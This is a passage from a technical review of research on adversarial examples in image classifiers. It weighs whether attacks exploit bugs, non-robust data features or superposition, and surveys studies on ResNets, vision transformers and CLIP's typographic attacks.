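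$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between clean photographs from the two classes. If an attack makes a model classify a dog as a plane, a score of 1 means the copies' predictions changed as much as they would between a real dog and a real plane. A score near 0 means they hardly changed, which Crawford and colleagues treat as the sign of a bug.

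They attacked ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and scored only the attacks that changed the network's label.

| Attack limit | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: successes scoring below 0.10 | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: successes scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
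| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

They conclude that weak attacks on ordinary networks mostly use bugs and strong attacks mostly use non-robust features. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share scoring below 0.10 likewise fell, from 34.7% at an attack strength of 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

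These shares are of successful attacks only. At 1/255, most attacks on the ordinary network fail, so low-scoring successes account for only about a fifth of all test images. At 3/255, almost all attacks succeed, and low-scoring successes account for more than a third of all test images. Bugs therefore become more common at first, even though their share of successful attacks falls.

Nakkiran found a bug for nearly every image at 8/255, so the 0.2% at that limit does not mean that the network has few bugs within it. An ordinary attack keeps lowering its error after the label has changed, and when allowed larger changes it also alters patterns that the copies use. Nakkiran writes that whether adversarial inputs are features or bugs "depends on how you find them".

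The 64.3% at 1/255 may overstate how many attacks are bugs. A change this small fools the network mainly on images it was already unsure about. Suppose the perturbation slightly weakens a dog pattern that all five networks use. The attacked network was nearly undecided, so it switches to "plane", while the copies' confidence in "dog" only drops from 99.9% to 98%. The score would then be about 0.09, and the attack would count as a bug even though it altered a real feature of the data.

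### Instability and sharp minima

Bugs also behave differently when the image is altered again. Networks usually train on randomly changed copies of each photograph, a practice called augmentation, so that they learn patterns that survive those changes. Crawford and colleagues trained with flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, then applied the same changes to images attacked at 16/255. Images from the standard attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time and reverted to the correct one 4.5% of the time. Images from Nakkiran's attack kept the target label only 3.9% of the time and reverted 85.7% of the time. Checking for this instability could help detect bugs, but it would miss most standard attacks.

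The second term in Nakkiran's search may inflate the 85.7% because it strengthens the evidence for the correct class while the first term hides that evidence from one network. But the second term can't easily explain why the wrong label disappears after a slight crop or rotation.

Plots of the network's error suggest why. Crawford and colleagues moved an attacked image in two random directions and measured the error against the target class. Around a low-scoring image, the error was small only in a narrow dip, which they call a sharp minimum. Around a high-scoring image, the dip was about as wide as around a natural photograph. They show these plots only for example images.

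They then tested whether training against sharpness removes bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose error stays low even when the weights themselves shift slightly:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\epsilon\|<r} L(w+\epsilon, x, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has the same form as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) but perturbs the image instead of the weights. With SAM, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at a perturbation size of 1/255, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 3/255, accuracy under attack was only 7.5%.

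Other researchers had suggested that SAM helps by making networks learn more robust features. To check, Crawford and colleagues measured how large a perturbation an attacker needed to fool a network using the gradients of its copies. The average was about 3/255 both with and without SAM, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs but leave the non-robust features as fragile as before.

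Part of the fall in low scores could come from SAM making separately trained copies of a network more alike. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared the classes that separately trained networks assign to points on planes that each pass through three photographs. Two ResNet-18s agreed on 83.7% of the points after ordinary training and on 87.2% with SAM. More attacks would transfer between more similar networks, so fewer would score near zero even if the networks had just as many flaws. But this would not explain the higher accuracy at 1/255.

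In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each image's label, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on. Even after 50 such directions, the perturbations on ordinary networks were still hard to see. Random mixtures of the directions usually reached another class at only a slightly greater distance. This would be unlikely if the errors sat in small isolated pockets around each photograph, as Crawford and colleagues' description of bugs as irregular blind spots might suggest. The finding rules out isolated pockets as a general explanation, but it doesn't show what bugs look like, because the study did not separate perturbations that transfer to other models from those that don't. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues also found that adversarial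 training makes the boundaries between classes flatter.

### Networks trained on robustified images

Bugs could explain why a network trained on the "robustified" images is so much less accurate under strong attacks than an adversarially trained one (2.0% against 61.6% at 8/255). If the network learned robust features from those images but still had its bugs, attacks on it should mostly score near zero.

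Crawford and colleagues found the opposite, with only 9.6% of successful attacks on this network scoring below 0.10 at 8/255. This fits their view that the network had relearned non-robust features. Filtering the images cannot force the network to use them as the adversarially trained one did, because a dataset doesn't determine which features a network extracts. However, the 9.6% figure depends on counting every flaw that the copies share as a feature of the data.

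### Does transfer between copies indicate a feature?

Crawford and colleagues justify their measure by pointing out that networks trained from different starting weights end up with similar decision boundaries. The comparison by Somepalli and colleagues supports this for convolutional networks such as ResNets, but less so for other types, such as vision transformers, which classified 75.1% of the points the same way. The comparison also covers planes running between photographs, whereas an attack follows a direction chosen because the network behaves badly there. Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail where performance varies greatly between training runs, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum.

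Copies of a network can share a flaw because they share a training set. In the squares task, every copy trained to fit the labels would have to memorise the same mislabelled images. If this made their outputs change sharply in the same places, attacks would transfer between copies and score high, even though the data contain no fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues' original argument concerns classifiers trained on independent samples. Training each copy on different photographs would bring the measure closer to that argument but leave less data for each network.

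Copies of a model can also compress their inputs in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data for which they could calculate the true class after any perturbation, and counted an attack as successful only if it left that class unchanged. When the inputs were independent, different starting weights led to different internal arrangements of the features, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, transfer rose to 98%. The data shaped the arrangement, but the networks were vulnerable because they compressed many features into few dimensions. A high score on Crawford and colleagues' measure would not distinguish vulnerability caused by this compression from a non-robust feature.

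A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because the attack may exploit a feature of the data that the other model didn't learn. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), attacks on ordinary handwritten digits transferred between linear and quadratic classifiers more than 60% of the time. After the researchers added an artificial pattern to the images, the two types of classifier learned different predictive patterns, and the attacks that exploited those patterns didn't transfer.

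Even networks of the same type may use the same features differently. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) distinguished attacks that make a second network predict the same wrong class from those that make it predict a different wrong class. With one simple attack, the second network predicted a different wrong class in about 20% of cases, even when both networks had the same architecture and starting weights. They argue that these images contain non-robust features of both wrong classes, and that the two networks weight those features differently. Nakkiran's transfer rates exclude these cases because they count only the intended class, while Crawford and colleagues' measure includes them because it responds to any change in the copies' predictions.

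Different weights could also produce attacks that do not transfer at all. In the toy problem with 400 weakly predictive numbers, suppose one classifier gives the first 200 a weight of 1.5 and the rest 0.5, while the others weight all 400 equally. An attacker raises the first 200 numbers by 0.6 and lowers the rest by 0.6. The plain average does not change, so neither do the outputs of the equal-weight classifiers, but the uneven classifier now mistakes about 96% of inputs from class −1 for class +1.

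The attack would score zero even though every number the attacker changed is a real predictive feature. Training on such images would not help a new classifier much either, because the raised and lowered numbers are evidence for opposite classes. The uneven weighting is a flaw of one trained model, but the attack exploits it by changing features of the data.

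## Interference between features that share the same neurons

A layer of a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this may be the main cause of adversarial inputs. In their account, an attacker slightly changes many overlapping features at once, and the small side effects add up to a large error in the value the network reads for one feature.

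### Why directions overlap

If each direction in the weighted sum $h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$ has length 1, a network can measure feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's actual strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. Each other feature contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with $v_j$. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones.

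A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A plane has room for two, so a third must overlap at least one of them. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives a lower limit. With $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, the overlap of at least one pair, ignoring its sign, must reach

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

The unavoidable overlap is 0.20 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, but only 0.03 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-18 predicts from 512 numbers. These overlaps can be small in a large network, so an attacker has to combine many of them.

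Training leaves some overlap between features because most features are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features that share a single number. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, and treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both occur in one input in 10,000, where they cancel and the network detects neither. If the number represented only one feature, the network would miss the other in one input in 100.

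The same survey describes three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, the network can recover it exactly by treating negative readings as zero. If all three are equally active, they cancel, leaving the same activations as an input with no features. Ordinary data may almost never contain that combination, but an attacker can look for it.

### How small nudges add up

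Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker can change the strength of each one separately. Raising all 400 by 0.025 moves the reading of the target by $400 \times 0.025 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. (If some overlaps are negative, the attacker lowers those features instead.) The perturbation has length $\sqrt{400} \times 0.025 = 0.5$. A perturbation of the same length applied to the target alone moves its reading by only 0.5.

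Ordinary variation moves the reading much less. If each feature changes by 0.025 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the reading typically moves by about $\sqrt{400} \times 0.025 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. A network can suppress interference of this size by subtracting a constant, say 0.3, and treating anything below zero as absent. Subtracting 0.3 from the attacker's 1.0 would still leave 0.7.

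The indirect attack beats the direct one when the number of features that overlap the target exceeds one divided by the square of the overlap. For an overlap of 0.1, this means more than 100 features. The best attack combines the two, also raising the target slightly, and moves the reading by about 1.12.

The arithmetic is nearly the same as in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where 400 weak cues added up to a reliable one. But each of those cues was evidence for the class, while the 400 features here may be related to the target only because the network stores them in the same space.

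The example exaggerates the attacker's freedom, because a real attacker changes pixels and cannot set each feature separately. But the example also covers only one layer. Gorton and Lewis point out that false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues (2022) were the first to connect superposition to attacks. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list:

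$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, so $W^\top W$ contains all the overlaps between features. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the constants $b$ can suppress small interference. The researchers controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. As features became rarer, the network packed more of them into the same space. According to Shi and colleagues, vulnerability to perturbations one tenth as long as the average input more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far this explains attacks on real networks.

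Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions, training 30 networks at different levels of sparsity. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension. They estimated this from the squared lengths of the feature directions, which are about 1 for features the network has learned and near 0 for features it ignores. The measure had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability.

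That figure applies to the attack Elhage and colleagues used, which calculates the worst perturbation for each output feature directly from the weights. Gorton and Lewis's main experiments use a one-step gradient attack. In those experiments, vulnerability generally rises with superposition but drops markedly when the features form opposite pairs, like the two features that share one number. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop. It may occur because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so there is little interference to add up.

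Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because sparser inputs leave more of the network's outputs switched off and so harder to move. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training new networks on a mix of clean and perturbed inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks held fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network's average overlap was about twice that of the adversarially trained one.

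The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number. In an example from Stevinson and colleagues, two networks each store three classes in a plane but have different weak points. Both put class 1 at $(1, 0)$ and class 2 at $(0, 1)$. The first network puts class 3 halfway between them, at $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the second puts it at $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 moves along $(-1, 1)$. In the first network this direction is perpendicular to class 3, so evidence for class 3 doesn't help the attacker. In the second, lowering the evidence for class 3 helps a great deal.

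An early critic of the superposition account objected to its measure of "features per dimension" because, in many networks, multiplying the weights by a constant would raise this number without changing which class the network predicts. One reply was that the toy networks use the same weights to compress the input features and to reconstruct them, so rescaling the weights would spoil the output. The measure is sound for these networks but not for ordinary classifiers.

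### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Researchers cannot set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could only test whether adversarial training reduces it. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of different sizes. If a network stores fewer features with less overlap, an autoencoder limited to 8, 16 or 32 features at a time should reconstruct its activations more accurately. Reconstruction accuracy increased with the network's robustness.

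Gorton and Lewis write that they have no other explanation for this, but Shi and colleagues caution that nobody has tested the possible confounders. For example, adversarial training might make a network discard information, so that its activations vary in fewer directions. The activations would then be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

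Gorton and Lewis also counted active autoencoder features on clean and attacked images. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features that are inactive on the clean image. The table gives the average count per layer for a one-step gradient attack and PGD.

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Block 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
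| Block 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Block 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Block 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

A correction dated 15 September 2025 fixed a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images. The paper's main text still gives increases of up to four times, but the largest increase in these counts is 2.8 times, for PGD in the last block.

The PGD figures fit the account because the excess mostly grows from layer to layer, as expected if false readings in one layer cause more in the next. The one-step attack fits less well because its excess almost disappears by the last block. One-step attacks also often fool undefended networks, so a large excess of features may result from PGD's longer search and not be what changes the label. Some of the extra features could also be autoencoder errors, since the attacked activations differ from those it was trained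 on.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Each input in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial data is a list of numbers divided into groups, one per class, and the true class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and computes a score $w_c^\top h$ for each of $k$ classes. When $k$ is larger than $m$, the class directions $w_c$ have to overlap.

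The perturbation of a given length that does most to raise the score of class $t$ over that of class $s$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, each number in the input pushes the activations roughly along its own class's direction. The best attack therefore changes each number in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction and $w_t - w_s$. An attack that turns class 2 into class 6 may also raise the numbers for class 3 and lower those for class 5, although the true answer depends on neither. These changes look arbitrary to someone who sees only the input list.

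PGD, which does not use this formula, found nearly the same perturbations. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with ninety classes in thirty. Random perturbations scored about 0, but they are a weak baseline. In an independent replication, random perturbations that happened to fool the network scored 0.64 with six classes and 0.21 with ninety.

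Shi and colleagues add that the formula does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it describes the best attack on any network of this linear form, including one whose directions do not overlap. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed the overlaps. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without also changing the true class. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the perpendicular class's numbers.

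They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, accuracy is only 92.0% even though the 1,000 attacks failed, probably because accuracy also falls when the network makes ordinary mistakes or when a perturbation changes the input's true class.

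These figures help answer another of the early critic's objections, that a network with more features might be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, whether or not they overlap. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%, despite having fewer features. The first network also had more dimensions, which seem to help in their own right, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of features.

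The experiment without compression removes the overlaps between features by changing the width of the layer relative to the number of classes. Shi and colleagues note that this is not possible for a network that needs more features than it has dimensions, so the result cannot show how robust such a network could become at its existing width.

### Why similar arrangements make attacks transfer

The formula also suggests why an attack might work on a second network. Suppose the second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's. Rotation leaves every overlap unchanged, so the best perturbation is the same for both, even though their weights look different. If the second network arranges its classes differently, nudges that added up in the first network partly cancel in the second.

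The arrangement is affected by which features occur together in the data. Stevinson and colleagues placed the classes on a ring and made neighbours tend to be active together, which fixed the order of the directions, and 98% of attacks transferred. When they linked the classes only in pairs, the arrangements partly matched and 33% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues expected networks to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little with each other. The replication found the same trend in how adversarial inputs transfer between networks, but when space was limited, the directions of features that often occurred together moved closer and merged. This does not undermine the mechanism for transfer, which requires only that different networks learn the same arrangement.

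Ilyas and colleagues also attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the data, but specifically to patterns that predict the label. In the interference account, the data matter because they determine which features share neurons. Two features could interfere in every network trained on a dataset even if neither helps predict the other's class.

Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights arranged the classes similarly, with cats close to dogs, for example. But when they started from a network already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy approached 100% and the classes ended up evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. If attacks transfer between networks like these, either the networks share an arrangement in an earlier layer or something else causes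 the transfer.

### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To look for interference in photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how far each perturbation pushed the image towards every class, and compared this with what they had predicted from the overlaps in the narrow layer. They left out the original class and the new one, where agreement would be automatic. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted.

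The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with attacks of up to 2/255.

| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation with predicted pushes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations support the claim that overlaps between features shape the attack when the network has few dimensions to represent them. Stevinson and colleagues also produced the effect without a narrow layer by increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The activations' effective dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

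The last column is harder to reconcile with the account. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity, because a wider layer improved accuracy on blurred or noisy images but barely changed accuracy under attack. But the average overlap fell by four fifths across the same networks. If overlaps in this layer determined a network's vulnerability, the widest network should have been much more robust. Instead, it lost 75 percentage points of accuracy under attack, compared with 46 for the narrowest.

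Overlaps in the final layer thus seem to affect which perturbation PGD finds more than whether it finds one. Earlier layers may also have plenty of interference, but this experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may be the main cause where capacity is scarce and a secondary one elsewhere.

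### Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, networks trained to resist attacks should have less of it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a range of networks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated every feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity. From the shares they computed an effective number of features:

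$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If 100 features are equally active, $F$ is 100. If one feature accounts for half the activity and 50 others share the rest equally, $F$ is only about 14. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In toy models, where the overlaps are known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with them.

Adversarial training raised the effective number of features by up to 100% on image tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on those with ten. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with a single layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity and removes features from one without it. Some results fit this explanation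 less well, such as those with three classes, where moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. The growth in the deep layers disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. That growth seems to contradict Gorton and Lewis, who inferred less superposition in robust ResNet-18s. Both results could be right, though, because Gorton and Lewis's networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of ten and so probably had less capacity to spare.

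The effective number of features measures how evenly activity is spread across an autoencoder's dictionary. It does not measure interference, because it doesn't capture which directions overlap. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons, because the count depends on how the autoencoder was set up. A robust network could hold more features but arrange them so that interference does less harm, which would fit Gorton and Lewis's finding that the number of features per dimension does not fully determine robustness. Interference could then still cause vulnerability, but the simplest prediction of that idea, that robust networks hold fewer features, would be wrong.

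### Deep, narrow networks

The early critic's main objection was that if superposition makes networks vulnerable, deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters. A narrow layer has fewer dimensions, so it should need more superposition to carry the same information. But Huang and colleagues (2022) had found that deep, narrow networks are harder to attack.

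One reply was that the account makes no such prediction, because there is no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow network if both networks learn the same features and have the same number of neurons. The critic answered that the amount of superposition depends on how much information each layer has to carry per neuron.

Neither side's argument settles the matter. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so with the same total number of parameters, a network half as wide can have four times as many layers and twice as many neurons. Whether the narrower network needs more superposition depends on whether each layer has to carry all the features or only those that later layers need. Depth may also affect robustness for reasons unrelated to superposition. The finding counts against a simple version of the account, in which narrower layers always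 make a network less robust, but a direct test would have to measure how much features overlap in both kinds of network.

Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from the evidence as a whole that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks and whether attacks need it.

### Nameless perturbations, nameable features

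Interference would explain why a perturbation looks like noise even if every feature it disturbs is familiar. Suppose the target in the 400-feature example is "wing", and the other features include "striped", "wet" and "indoors". The attacker changes these features at the same time only because their directions overlap with the direction for "wing". Someone who knew the directions could list the parts of the perturbation and explain what each one contributes, even though no single description fits the whole.

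The account therefore falls between the idea that attacks use patterns without names and the idea that they switch recognisable concepts on or off. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of a feature and the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on the network, because the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in one where it interferes with them. A feature such as "striped" could be easy to see and hard to remove from a picture but still useful to an attacker, who needs to change its strength only slightly.

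Interference alone would not explain one earlier result, because a new network would not learn to recognise planes from nudges to "wet" and "indoors". But Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations also combine features useful for the task.

The disturbed features in the truck attack have names because the researchers looked only at class scores, which come with labels such as "horse" and "ship". Features in the middle of a network have no labels, and the ResNet-18 counts measure how many more of them become active under attack without identifying any.

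## Whether adversarial images contain concepts people recognise

Testing whether an attack works through recognisable concepts requires finding out what the features it disturbs represent. Some researchers have decomposed the changes that attacks make to a model's activations, and others have shown attacked images to people.

### Taking attacks apart inside the network

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, attacked five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes, such as taxi, zebra and banana, and used three gradient-based attacks, including PGD, to push every photograph towards each of the other seven classes. For each of the resulting 42,000 images they computed the change in the activations at a deep layer $L$:

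$$\tilde\delta = f_L(x+\delta) - f_L(x)$$

Here $f_L(x)$ is the layer's activations on image $x$. The change was larger in deeper layers. In the last layers of two of the networks, the cosine similarity between activations on clean and attacked images fell to about 0.2 under the stronger attacks.

Mikriukov and colleagues then measured how many directions were needed to describe these changes. In a ResNet-50 layer with 2,048 dimensions, about 55 directions accounted for half of the variance under PGD and about 485 for 90% of it. In a ResNet-18 layer with 512 dimensions, the figures were about 59 and 298. They conclude that the perturbation consists of a few meaningful directions. "A few" fits the ResNet-18 poorly, since 90% of the variance took more than half as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and counting directions does not test whether they are meaningful.

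Their causal test is more informative. They used a method that describes the changes as sums of just three components, then took the clean activations $h$ and added only the part of the attack that lay along one component $m$:

$$h' = h + \gamma\,(\tilde\delta \cdot m)\,m, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

One or two of the three components were typically enough to lower the network's confidence in the original class and raise its confidence in the target, though more slowly than the whole change did. The remaining component usually raised the network's confidence in the original class.

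The effective components depended on the target class and hardly at all on the starting class. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the components from all attacks towards "taxi" in the ResNet-50 and found two large groups of about 20 similar directions each. The attacks covered 21 combinations of seven starting classes and three attack methods, so each group is about the size expected if each combination contributed one component. Attacks on a banana and on a fire truck therefore seem to push the activations in much the same directions.

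Mikriukov and colleagues call a component a concept because it recurs, and they note that people cannot always interpret such components, so what looks like an attack switching on a "taxi" signal may not be a concept people would recognise. Any successful attack has to raise whatever the final layers use to recognise taxis, whether it works through non-robust features, interference or a flaw of that one network, so all three explanations predict shared directions for each target.

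To support the concept account specifically, the components would have to correspond to something like a taxi's yellow paint or roof sign. The study has only a few examples of this kind, and they are mixed. In images of fire trucks attacked towards "taxi", a component for windshields remained but responded to different parts of them. One of the stronger attacks also introduced a component that the team could not interpret.

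### Probes for colours and shapes

In *Explanations as Defense*, Moore, Nakhleh and colleagues (2021) chose four concepts in advance, "yellow", "orange" (the colour), "circle" and "spheroid", and trained probes for them at each layer of a ResNet. They then compared the probes' readings for photographs of oranges, the same photographs after an attack had changed the network's label to "lemon", and photographs of real lemons. They concluded that attacks on ordinary networks may well alter meaningful concepts, although they had reasoned that a change invisible to people should not affect them.

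The attacks only had to produce some wrong label, and Moore and colleagues point out that such attacks on ImageNet tend to change the label to a similar class. An orange and a lemon differ mainly in colour and shape, so an attack that changes the label from one to the other has little else to alter. An attack from "orange" to "bus" would be a harder test of whether adversarial images contain concepts people recognise.

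A preliminary experiment on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with text, did use chosen targets. The experimenters trained probes to detect colours and shapes, using pictures of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables. As they perturbed a picture of a lemon until the classifier labelled it a tomato, the probe readings at the last layer fell for "ovaloid" and rose for "sphere". When they turned a lemon into a banana, the reading for "yellow" stayed the same, as expected if the attack changed only the concepts on which the two fruits differ.

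A simpler explanation is that the probes may have learned to recognise particular fruits and vegetables. A probe that has seen only fruit and vegetables can learn "sphere" by recognising tomatoes and oranges. Its reading would then rise whenever the network moved towards "tomato", even if no signal for roundness was involved. Similarly, a "yellow" probe that recognised both lemons and bananas would stay constant as the network moved between the two. The experimenters were not fully confident that the probes measured the intended concepts, and they showed only a few images. Training the "sphere" probe on balls and marbles and then applying it to attacked images of fruit would separate the two explanations.

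### Small parts of familiar things

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. A perturbation could then add evidence for whiskers without adding anything a viewer would call a whisker. Springer et al. describe such features as entangled with robust ones, unlike dataset artefacts that are unrelated to the visible animal.

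They combined the two experiments of Ilyas and colleagues by training a classifier on the relabelled images and testing it on robustified photographs. The classifier should learn only non-robust features from the relabelled images, and the only useful features in the photographs should be those an adversarially trained network uses. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the classifier would score at chance.

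| Training images | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, robustified test | Nine ImageNet classes, ordinary test | Nine ImageNet classes, robustified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |
| (Guessing) | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

With random targets, accuracy was more than twice chance on both robustified sets. Faint traces of visible features could explain some of this. Springer and colleagues therefore treat accuracy with fixed targets as a lower bound, because visible features there point to the wrong label. That bound is only four percentage points above chance on CIFAR-10, but more than twice chance on the ImageNet classes.

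The results are good evidence that the two kinds of feature are linked, but not that the link consists of recognisable parts such as whiskers and noses. Adversarially trained networks are not perfectly robust, so using one as a filter may copy some fragile patterns into the robustified images, whether or not those patterns are parts of anything visible. Springer and colleagues also did not isolate the small patterns and ask people what they were. A few pixels from a whisker might look like a short dark line, which a person could describe but would be unlikely to connect with a cat.

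### Attacks made of words and objects

Some adversarial images contain recognisable concepts because researchers put them there. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes attacks on CLIP that consist of writing in the image. When the word "iPod" was printed eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten note on an apple misleads CLIP in the same way.

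CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and some of its neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name or symbol. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activate this neuron and make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. In this case, people can name both the change to the picture and the internal signal it affects.

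It is debatable how mistaken CLIP is in such cases. Better wording of the candidate labels greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that CLIP represents both the apple and the paper on it, and that a choice between "apple" and "iPod" discards half of that information.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, automated the search for adversarial features that people can name. They adjusted the internal representation of an image generator (a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture) instead of individual pixels. This tends to change textures, shapes and objects, so people can often describe the result. They used these images to guess which features a classifier wrongly associates with a class, and tested the guesses by pasting one natural photograph into another.

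Suppose the generated images that a classifier labels "plane" often contain something like blue sky. An experimenter could then paste a patch of sky from an ordinary photograph into a picture of a dog. If the classifier labels the result "plane", sky is enough to mislead it. The patch comes from a photograph because its pixels haven't been optimised, while the generated images might also contain faint patterns that cause the label.

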